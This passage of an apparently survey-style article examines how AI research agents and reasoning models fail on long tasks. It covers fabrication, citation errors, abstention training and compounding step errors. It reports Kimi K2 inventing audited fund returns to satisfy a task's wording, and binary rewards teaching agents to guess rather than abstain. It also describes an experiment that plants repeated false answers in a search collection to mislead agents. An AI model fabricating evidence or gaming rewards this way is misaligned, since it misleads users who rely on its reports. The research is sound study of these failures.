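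Generation accounted for 39% of the failures, retrieval for 33% and reasoning for 28%. The most common specific failure was "strategic content fabrication", at 19%, followed by not gathering enough outside information, at 16%. Failure to verify sources accounted for 9%. These are shares of all the failures found, so the 19% can't be compared with DeepHalluBench's 10% to 15%, which are shares of claims.

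In one fabricated passage, Kimi K2 reported that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023, although a private investor's returns are generally not public. The task required "authoritative empirical data support", and an agent that can't find such data can satisfy the wording by inventing it. Calling this "strategic" suggests an intention to deceive, which a finished report can't establish.

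In another example of neglected evidence, from DEFT, Gemini's agent estimated the size of the Chinese market for the carbon strips that carry current to metro trains. The agent took the replacement rate from a 2017 report on high-speed railways, even though it had found and cited a 2023 paper on strip wear in the Guangzhou metro.

Checklists can miss these problems. The English version of the agent MiroFlow satisfied 72% of the checklist items, the highest share, but only 23% of its citations supported the statements attached to them. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research satisfied 58% of the items, and 66% of its citations supported their statements.

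DEFT's judge models sometimes relied on memory to decide what was invented, which makes its labels less reliable. In a sample analysis in the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro called two dates in July 2025 "future events", though the paper is from December 2025. It also listed Obsidian Bases as fabricated software, but this is a real plugin that the makers of the note-taking app Obsidian released in 2025. DeepHalluBench is less prone to this mistake because it compares claims with the retrieved documents. Human experts and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed well on DEFT's labels, with scores of 0.82 and 0.85 for two agents, but only on the three broad groups, not the 14 kinds.

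### Which component makes the mistake

Many research agents consist of several agents. A searcher finds and condenses pages, a researcher writes notes from them, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) checks each agent's output against that agent's input. If the researcher's notes contain the Leipzig claim and the orchestrator repeats it with the same citation, the fault lies with an earlier agent.

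The component can make four kinds of mistake. It may write something its input doesn't support, rely on input that had no citation, drop the citation altogether, or keep too few of the citations needed. GPT-5 mini checks for these mistakes, and its judgement matched the human label on 76% of 50 sentences.

The results for Nvidia's AI-Q, on 20 tasks, vary enormously by component:

| Component of AI-Q | Outputs sampled | With a mistake |
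|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 200 | 70.8% |
| Searcher, summaries of several pages | 192 | 62.0% |
| Orchestrator | 193 | 30.9% |
| Planner | 121 | 22.0% |
| Searcher, snippets from one page | 189 | 3.8% |

Part of the contrast between 70.8% and 3.8% comes from differences between the tests. A snippet is a verbatim extract from one known page, so it can fail only by losing important context, while a sentence in the notes can fail in four ways. But MS-Agent, another of the systems, wrote its own summaries of single pages and made mistakes in only 0.9% of the sampled sentences, so combining several documents seems much riskier than condensing one. The choice of model matters too. AI-Q's researcher ran on a small Nvidia model and its orchestrator on GPT-5.2, so the experiment can't separate the difficulty of the job from the ability of the model.

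The orchestrator nevertheless accounted for 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and the researcher for only 14.8%. One reason is that much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. Another is the tracing method, which starts from the report, works backwards and stops at the first mistake. If the researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in the final reports were unsupported statements, and the rest were problems with citations.

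An AI agent can cite real sources for an invented claim, as AI-Q did with a claim about the US Space Force. Its search service summarised several articles about a new office for operations near the Moon and added that the office would put its tracking data into shared databases. None of the articles contained this. The researcher repeated the claim with links to two of them, and the orchestrator put a softened version in the report with three citations. All three links lead to real articles on the right subject, so a reader has to open them to discover that they don't support the claim.

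Hirsch and colleagues then tried two simple fixes on 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving it the original snippets instead of the researcher's notes raised the share to 69.7%. Neither change noticeably affected report quality. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gains are plausible but not certain.

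### Early and repeated evidence

Zhan and colleagues also found that the number of retrieved passages the agents used fell steeply in the later stages of a run, even when the new material was more relevant. They call this an anchor effect. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent hardly changed the pattern on 20 tasks, so it may come from how the agent is built. The drop could also be harmless, since later searches often confirm what the agent has already found and give it less to add.

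They also report that the agents prefer repetition. Among the most relevant clusters, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. But this gap could appear without any preference, because a cluster counts as used if the agent used any passage in it, which gives large clusters more chances to be counted. If an agent picked each passage at random with 10% probability, it would ignore 90% of single-passage clusters and only 66% of four-passage clusters.

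Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) give better evidence in *EchoSpec* because they controlled the repetition. They took questions that agents had answered correctly from a Wikipedia collection, then added paraphrased copies of a false answer to the collection, leaving the page with the right answer in place. One copy overturned 29% to 48% of the correct answers in their main comparison. Across a wider set of models and agents, eight copies overturned 58% to 73%. Eight copies of a true answer raised accuracy sharply.

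The copies worked mainly by filling the top of the search results. With eight copies, the three examined agents reached the original page in only 20% to 31% of runs, down from 53% to 72% with one. When they reached it, they gave the false answer 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% when they didn't. Runs that reach the page may involve easier questions, which would exaggerate this contrast. Still, eight web pages repeating 1872 would probably mislead an agent mainly by keeping it from finding the dictionary entry.

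### Questions that have no answer

When the evidence is missing, the best response is usually to abstain. Zhan and colleagues wrote 25 unanswerable questions, each by changing one detail of a solvable question so that it had no answer. One example is to find a university founded between 2000 and 2003 that had celebrated the 50th anniversary of an overseas campus by 2023. They spent about half an hour per question confirming that it was unanswerable, then mixed the questions with 25 answerable ones from BrowseComp.

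| System | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined (implied) | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 16% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen | 0% | 48% | 72% |
| Grok | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

The middle column is calculated from the published overall rate of declining and may be off by a question or two, because each system had two tries at every question. Gemini and Grok almost never declined an unanswerable question. Qwen and Salesforce declined most of them but got none of the answerable ones right. Salesforce declined both kinds equally often, which suggests it gave up whenever a search was hard. Only OpenAI and Qwen were clearly more likely to decline when there was no answer. A system that declined everything would have scored 50% overall, better than any of the six.

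Declining an answerable question isn't always a mistake, either, because the agent may have found nothing to answer from.

Much newer models also rarely abstain. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the relevant articles from a Wikipedia index and put 557 questions to agents that searched it. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on 0.4% of one set of questions and 2.0% of the other. It gave a wrong or hedged answer to about half the questions. It answered about 41% correctly, but from memory, so the search results didn't support those answers either. The instructions in these runs didn't tell the model to rely only on what it found, so answering from memory was arguably reasonable. But when the instructions told it to answer "unknown" if it found no supporting evidence, it still abstained only about 20% of the time.

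A search tool normally returns its best matches even if none is relevant, which is part of the difficulty. Chandradevan and colleagues used advance knowledge of which questions had no evidence to have the tool report that it had found nothing reliable. The average abstention rate of two open-weight Qwen3 models rose from 23% to 97%, while that of Opus 5.5 stayed below 5%. A practical detector based on the search engine's scores identified only 16% to 37% of the questions without evidence. A strict judge model identified more, but it also blocked about a third of the answerable questions.

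### Training search agents to abstain

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and learns from a reward. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the reward favors guessing over abstaining, as it does on a test graded only right or wrong. Yang and colleagues found direct evidence that such grading can teach a model to guess. They trained a small Qwen model this way, and within 100 training steps its abstention rate on questions whose evidence they had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%.

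Paying the agent to abstain is the obvious fix, but a fixed payment can backfire. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that a reward of just 0.05 made a model with no prior search training refuse 99.9% of questions. Refusing is much easier than learning to search. They instead tied the reward to how often the model had previously answered each question correctly:

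reward for abstaining = 1 − *p*^γ

Here *p* is the earlier success rate and γ is a setting called courage. With γ = 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.45 on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 on one that it gets right half the time. Abstaining is the better choice only when the chance of being right is below about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the model abstains too often and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

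Averaged over three question sets, a model that had already learned to search went from 552 right and 436 wrong answers per 1,000 questions to 529 right and 279 wrong. It lost 23 right answers but avoided 157 wrong ones, a tradeoff most users would accept. The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a Wikipedia search tool. All the test questions had answers, so the results show that the model learned when it was likely to fail, but not necessarily that it could detect missing evidence.

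Yang and colleagues deleted evidence during training and subtracted λ points for each wrong answer. Under this scoring, an agent that has found the decisive page should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO, a standard training method, can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. GRPO takes several attempts at the same question and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. If two attempts abstain and two are wrong, the rewards are 0, 0, −λ and −λ. The average is −λ/2 and the standard deviation is λ/2, so the abstentions score +1 and the wrong answers −1 whether λ is 0.1 or 9. Skipping the division restores the effect of the penalty's size.

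They also rewarded the agent for reaching the decisive page, regardless of its answer. Before that, they trained it on example searches that continued past the repeated claims. After this training, eight false copies overturned 29% to 31% of its correct answers, at least 30 percentage points less than for comparable agents. The agent still reached the decisive page on only about a quarter of the questions.

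## How errors accumulate when the steps are given

In the savings problem, the agent has nothing to find or plan, but a mistake in any of the thirty multiplications makes the final balance wrong. The risk depends on the number of steps and on step accuracy, the probability that the agent gets a single step right.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

If the accuracy of each step is *p*, the chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting through *t* steps without an error is *p*^*t*. At 99% accuracy per step, all thirty multiplications come out right 74% of the time.

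The horizon length is the number of steps at which the chance of an error-free run falls to a chosen level *s*, usually 50%. Setting *p*^*H* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* × ln *p* = ln *s*, so

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Step accuracy | Chance of 30 correct steps | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 14 steps | 4 steps |
| 99% | 74% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
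| 99.99% | 99.7% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a single-step score, but it makes the 50% horizon about ten times as long. When the error rate is small, this horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

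The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of going wrong, whatever happened before it. It also assumes that the agent never recovers, so a single mistake ruins the run. Sinha and colleagues use the formula only as an illustration, and their experiments show that the first assumption is false for many models.

### A running sum with everything supplied

One task tests only whether a model can carry out steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57. The model needs no other knowledge and no plan of its own, because the dictionary and the sequence of words supply both. The wide range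 of numbers makes it unlikely that a later mistake will cancel an earlier one.

The main tests used open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to give the total directly without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, which means more than half of its runs contained an error by then. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. By the formula, Qwen3-32B's step accuracy must have averaged about 95.5% or less.

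Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although nearly all the models could do a single step easily. Models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Some of the measured errors were in formatting rather than arithmetic. About a tenth of replies broke the required format, and the share was higher for Qwen3-8B, which often wrote out the addition inside its answer.

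### Self-conditioning

A model with a wrong total can still do the next addition correctly. If the model has written 58 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 10, then 68 is a correct update of a wrong total. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured turn accuracy, which depends only on whether the change from one total to the next is correct. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on, whereas it would have stayed flat if step accuracy were constant.

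One possible reason is that models get worse as their context, the text they have to take into account, gets longer. Another is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. These effects are hard to separate in an ordinary run because a longer context usually contains more errors.

To separate the effects of context length and earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, controlled the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history has no errors, any drop since the first turn must come from the length of the context, and any further drop when errors are added to a history of the same length must come from the errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with an error-free history, and it kept falling as the researchers added errors.

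Larger models stayed more accurate over a long, correct history, and very large ones, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But size didn't stop their accuracy from dropping when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and after many wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

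The effect did disappear in the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on, which makes the model write out its reasoning before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that these models learned to think through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. They may have been adding up the whole list again, which is possible here because every word is still in the context.

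Gemma3 models told to think step by step still did worse when their history contained errors. Telling them to check their previous total helped at first but used up their context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing models only their most recent turns worked better, but this is safe only when the last total contains everything the next step needs.

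An error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, process a list of records and number each one. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When Serval secretly added 10 to one of its numbers, all 20 runs kept adding 1 from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. Checkpoints, which are stored values known to be correct, rely on this effect.

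Serval also found that step accuracy depends on what surrounds the step. Inserting irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs, although the counting was no harder.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotations of failed agent runs. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a shopping benchmark and 48% on a simulated household benchmark resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because an agent that repeats a failed action may be influenced by its own history, or may just fail to find a better action.

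### How many steps in one reply

The researchers also used this task to measure how much a model can do in a single reply. They gave the model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, four large non-thinking models managed at most six words. In 2025, the results for thinking models were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

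These lengths use an 80% threshold, so they aren't comparable with 50% horizons. If the formula held, GPT-5's step accuracy would be about 99.99% and its 50% horizon about 6,800 words. With only 20 to 50 runs per model, chance could easily explain the gap between Claude and Grok, but not the gap between GPT-5 and the rest. Adding up a list isn't strictly a reasoning chain, because a model can add the numbers in any order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do in parallel, and again found that models could do little without written reasoning.

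In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) used a stricter chain. They had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. With one provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of them (62%) were correct. By the formula, that implies a step accuracy of about 99.75%. Another 71 runs never produced a code, and nearly half stopped within the first 24 calls. Some of the 71 were development runs that the researchers had aborted, so they aren't all failures of the model. Counting all 71 as failures would lower the success rate to 20%.

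The model succeeded only when the harness gave it back its earlier reasoning at each turn. Without that reasoning, it usually looped or stopped early. Deleting earlier reasoning therefore does not always help, even though the Qwen3 thinking models did well on the running sum without theirs.

Much newer models also do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asks models to write code for 3D worlds in which one event has to set off the next. In one of its tests, when the sequence had 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth of what they scored on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness. These scores are for whole simulations, so they can't be converted into step accuracy or compared with the running-sum results.

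### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper from Apple, argued that failures on long problems reveal a limit on reasoning itself. The researchers tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that could be made longer. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

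Accuracy on every puzzle fell to nearly zero once the puzzle passed a certain size. Close to that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they could have written more. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi, so that they only had to follow it, made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning skills that generalise to harder problems.

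Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was flawed. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for more than 12 or 13 disks wouldn't fit in the 64,000 tokens the models could write. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs of people were impossible because the boat was too small. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, most of the answers were right, though the trial was small.

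The complaint about the impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed them, along with the Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. The output limit explains little of what remains. Models started failing at seven or eight disks, where the solution easily fits within the limit, and on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen suggests that models chose to cut their answers short, but stopping early wouldn't explain the wrong moves in their lists. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) also let a model make one move at a time and see the result, and the collapse came no later. The correct programs aren't conclusive either, because a model could have recalled the standard solution, which is in many textbooks.

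Sinha and colleagues offer a third interpretation: the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but then failed to execute it. If finding the method had been the obstacle, supplying it should have helped. The formula shows how small errors could cause a collapse. If half of all runs contain an error by move 40, step accuracy is about 98.3%, and the chance of 255 correct moves is only 1.2%. Each added disk also doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move produces a sharp drop when success is plotted against the number of disks.

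But a constant error rate doesn't fit the shorter puzzles. At 98.3%, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only 58% of the time, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, likewise found that the simple formula fits their data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model directs attention to its input build up with length, and that the model makes a mistake when the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case of their model, accuracy on a task of length *c* is

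accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* measures the noise. The table compares this with the simple formula, with both set to give 50% at 100 steps:

| Steps | Constant step accuracy | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Accuracy stays close to perfect for longer and then drops more steeply, much as in Apple's results, even without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general version on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts and three models. It fitted very well in most cases but failed completely in one. A good fit shows that a sharp collapse is weak evidence of failed reasoning, though it doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is the real one.

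*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models can carry out the steps. Its system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that didn't use extended reasoning, proposed one move per call, with only the strategy, the previous move and the current position in its prompt. The program discarded overlong or badly formatted replies and accepted a move once it had three more votes than any other.

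This shows that a model can make every move of a long puzzle, but not that it could have found the strategy or noticed its own mistakes. The dispute is therefore partly about what "reasoning" means. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as producing a valid sequence of steps from start to goal, so an error in carrying out the steps counts as a failure of reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which following a supplied list isn't reasoning.

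Failed execution is the most convincing explanation for the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. It is less convincing for river crossing, where the models failed on a puzzle with three pairs of people that takes only 11 moves to solve. Very few errors should accumulate in 11 moves, so planning failures are more likely there.

### Hard steps and repeated votes

The success of voting depends on how errors are spread over the steps. If a model gets a move right with probability *p*, and all its wrong answers are the same, the chance that the right move wins by *k* votes is

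1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

At 99.9% accuracy per step, a single attempt at a million moves has almost no chance of finishing without an error. If each move is decided by a vote with a winning margin of three, the chance rises to about 99.9%. Errors still compound across the moves, but voting makes an error at each step much less likely.

Voting fails when a model usually makes the same mistake, because more votes make the wrong answer more certain to win. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, studied a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. Most moves had almost no errors, but on the longer versions o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. It helped to let the model work out several future moves before committing to one, because a bad move sometimes led to a visible contradiction. This way, o4-mini could solve puzzles of 195 moves, while voting on one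 move at a time failed beyond 143.

Hard steps also make average step accuracy misleading. If 194 moves are each 99.99% reliable and one is 30% reliable, the average is 99.6%. The formula then predicts success in 49% of runs, but the true figure is 29%. When errors cluster in certain runs, the formula instead underestimates success. If half of all runs are perfect and the other half have a step accuracy of 98%, the average is 99%. The formula then predicts that 13% of runs will get through 200 steps, but 51% will.

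### Errors an agent can undo

The formula fails most badly on search. In the GAIA runs of Yu and colleagues, MiroThinker succeeded 63% of the time. If success had required every step to be free of tool errors, its chance would have been 0.279^42, or less than one in 10^23.

A search can succeed even when many of its steps fail, because a query that returns nothing useful leaves the web unchanged and the agent can try another. If a question needs ten clean steps, anywhere among 42, and each step is independently clean with probability 27.9%, the agent has about a 77% chance of getting at least ten. Real failures are less independent than this, because a website that blocks the agent once will probably block it again. Still, the calculation shows how an agent can make errors on most of its steps and usually succeed.

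In the running sum, each total replaces the one before. A wrong total looks like a right one, whereas a failed search often produces an error message or an empty page. In the savings problem, the agent can't tell from the eighth year's multiplication that it used the wrong rate in the seventh.

Errors also accumulate in data analysis. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gives agents a long series of related analysis requests and sorts their wrong answers by cause. Errors tied to the length of the series made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. In the largest group, the agent did the current step correctly but started from an earlier wrong result. One early mistake can spoil many later answers, so these shares overstate how often agents make new mistakes of this kind.

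Whether an agent can recover from an error depends on how it uses the wrong result as well as on the type of task. An agent that wrongly notes "born 1872" after reading the obituary, and then searches only for events that fit that year, carries the error forward much as it would a wrong total. An agent that still has the table of interest rates can redo the savings calculation from the start, but it needs a reason to suspect that the balance is wrong.

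## Long problems in which the model plans its own steps

In the savings problem, the user supplied the whole procedure. Suppose instead that Varnholt's godfather could keep the £100 at any of three banks and move it once a year for a £1 fee, and that the user asks for the largest possible balance on Varnholt's thirtieth birthday. The arithmetic is no harder, but the agent now has to work out what to calculate.

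The agent's most important choice is how to break the problem up. There are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, ways to pick a bank for each year, far too many to check. But if two routes put the money in the same bank on the same date, the one with less money can never end up with more than the other, so the agent can drop that route. It only has to keep the best balance at each bank, which takes nine calculations a year, or about 270 in all.

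The agent then has to track three balances instead of one. If it started by choosing the highest rate each year and finds that the fees have cancelled out the gains, it has to backtrack, which means returning to an earlier choice and trying another. It has to recognise when an approach won't work. It also has to divide its effort sensibly, because a model that uses most of its output on the first ten years may never reach the thirtieth.

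### Easy steps in a hard problem

*LongCoT*, released in April 2026, is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-designed problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem has a short prompt and an answer that is easy to check, but solving it takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning. The steps form a graph, in which a step may need several earlier results and its own result may be used in several later steps. A model therefore has to keep track of some results long after computing them.

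When the benchmark was released, GPT 5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%, though newer models have since replaced both. The benchmark's designers say that frontier models can do each step on its own, so failures must come from a weakness in long reasoning. This rules out a lack of knowledge or skill for a particular step, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

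One problem is that a model can still make mistakes on manageable steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get through 231 dependent steps without an error only 9.8% of the time. A model with perfect plans could therefore score as low as GPT 5.2 did.

Testing the steps one at a time also removes the work of finding them. Every calculation in the three-bank problem is simple, but a model won't finish unless its plan includes keeping track of the best balance at each bank. A model may also reach its output limit before it finishes, an objection that commentators quoted in *give me a reason ing model* raised against Apple's puzzle experiments. A low LongCoT score could come from errors in individual steps, bad plans or a limit on output, and each would need a different remedy.

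### What happens when problems are joined

A cleaner test measures a model on each part alone and then on the parts together. *R-HORIZON* (2025) does this by joining existing problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. It removes a number that a problem depends on and defines that number in terms of the previous answer. For example, if the previous answer is 809 and the next problem needs a 4, the prompt defines the missing number as the previous answer minus 805. A model gets credit only if all its answers are right.

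If joining the problems did not lower accuracy, the chance of solving all of them would be the product of the separate success rates. The expected figures below approximate this by raising the accuracy on single problems to the power of the number of problems joined. AIME is an American high-school competition, and MATH500 is a set of generally easier problems.

| Model and problems | Accuracy on one | Number joined | Expected | Actual |
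|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 8 | 59% | 11.8% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Most scores are far below the expected ones, so compounding explains only part of the drop. The exception is Qwen3 on AIME 2024, where the score on the joined problems was almost as high as expected. Those problems had been online for a year longer, and the model may have memorized some of them well enough to need little reasoning.

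The researchers also joined problems that did not depend on each other. R1-Qwen-7B still scored below expectation, which suggests that length alone makes a task harder, but it did much worse when each problem depended on the previous answer.

They argue that each model has an effective reasoning length, beyond which its work deteriorates. As they joined more problems together, the typical position of an error settled at 4,000 to 6,000 tokens for a model with 7 billion parameters and 8,000 to 10,000 for one with 32 billion. This plateau is weaker evidence of deterioration than the gap between expected and actual scores, because it would appear even if the model never got worse. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps will make its first one after about 100 steps on average, whether the task has 1,000 steps or 10,000.

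Models also divided their effort badly. Even DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens on the early problems than on the later ones. Many models stopped after answering only some of the problems. They often checked their work, but in more than half of the problems they never looked back at anything before the current one. Putting the hard problems first helped the larger models, perhaps because they then put more effort into the problems that needed it.

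Training can reduce some of these failures. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems raised R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 48.3% to 57.9%, but its accuracy on pairs of problems barely changed, from 16.4% to 16.7%. Training on pairs raised accuracy to 65.4% on AIME 2024 and 34.1% on pairs.

R-HORIZON supplies the order of the problems and the formula that links them, so it tests how models track results and divide effort, but not how they choose a plan. LongCoT tests more of the planning but gives less information about why a model failed.

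### A chain that fails at its second problem

One of R-HORIZON's published examples joins four problems. A model trained only on single problems began with one about a game in which two players remove tokens from a pile. It reached the correct answer, 809, after generating 3,154 tokens of text.

In the next problem, Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop for *t* minutes. At a speed of *s* kilometres per hour, the outing takes 809 − 805 = 4 hours. At *s* + 2, it takes 2 hours and 24 minutes. The question is how long it takes at *s* + ½. The two times give two equations, whose solution is *s* = 2.5 and *t* = 24, so the answer is 204 minutes.

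When the model restated the problem, it left out the 4 hours. It wrote that walking at speed *s* "takes her t minutes in the shop", which merges two separate facts and loses one of the equations. With one equation and two unknowns, it eventually concluded that it couldn't compute the answer without the values of *s* and *t*. This was correct for the restated problem, but rereading the prompt would have shown the mistake. Instead, the model wrote that it had spent too much time.

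The next problem uses the answer 204 to set the surface area of a box at 54, and the last problem uses the answer to the box problem. The omission had already made the whole chain a failure under the all-or-nothing rule, although the model had made no arithmetic mistakes.

### Locating the first wrong step

The first wrong step is easier to find when the correct state after every step is known. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial tasks with 5 to 50 steps. In one, the model rotates and shifts a three-by-three grid of numbers. In another, it updates seven variables. In the third, it tracks alliances and rivalries among ten parties, where each new link can imply others. The model writes out the state after every step, and a program compares each state with the correct one. The paper calls the number of the first mismatched step *k*\*.

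For example, rotating a grid with rows 123, 456 and 789 clockwise gives 741, 852 and 963. Llama 3.3 wrote 321, 654 and 987, which is the mirror image of the original grid. This happened at step 2 of a ten-step problem, so *k*\* was 2, and the later steps started from the wrong grid.

The table gives the average *k*\* in failed runs, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Grid | Variables | Alliances |
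|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.5 (18.2%) | 17.7 (71.2%) | 4.3 (6.2%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 (22.0%) | 11.9 (30.0%) | 3.4 (3.2%) |
| DeepSeek | 8.1 (19.8%) | 9.9 (31.3%) | 3.5 (2.0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.5 (1.3%) | 3.9 (4.3%) | 3.0 (0.0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 (1.5%) | 3.3 (1.2%) | 2.9 (0.2%) |

The five models form ten pairs within each task, or 30 in total. In 25 of these pairs, the model with the later first error also had the higher accuracy. The measure clearly separates strong models from weak ones, but it often misorders models that are close together. Some of the relationship is automatic, since a model that makes its first error later will finish more of the short problems without one. Chapra and colleagues also say that *k*\* predicts accuracy better than parameter count does, but the makers of three of the five models don't publish that count.

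The measure also understates how far a strong model can get, because it includes only failed runs and a run of 50 steps can't have a first error after step 50. If the task never ended, the constant-accuracy formula would put Claude's first error at about step 77 on average, given its estimated step accuracy of 98.7% on the variables.

These results bear on the claim that LongCoT isolates length. Claude solved 55% of the variable problems with 50 steps but only 35% of the alliance problems with five. Problems with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty, partly because a single alliance step can change the relations among as many as 45 pairs. Claude solved none of 20 alliance problems with 15 steps, whether or not it was forced to restate every relationship after each step.

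Chapra and colleagues fit a constant accuracy per step to each model and task, and call the result geometric decay. The fit is rough in places. On the grid, Claude's score fell from 58% at five steps to 8% at 20, then stayed between 8% and 20% up to 50 steps. The fitted step accuracy predicts 23% at 20 steps and 2.5% at 50. With only 40 trials at each length, some of the mismatch is noise.

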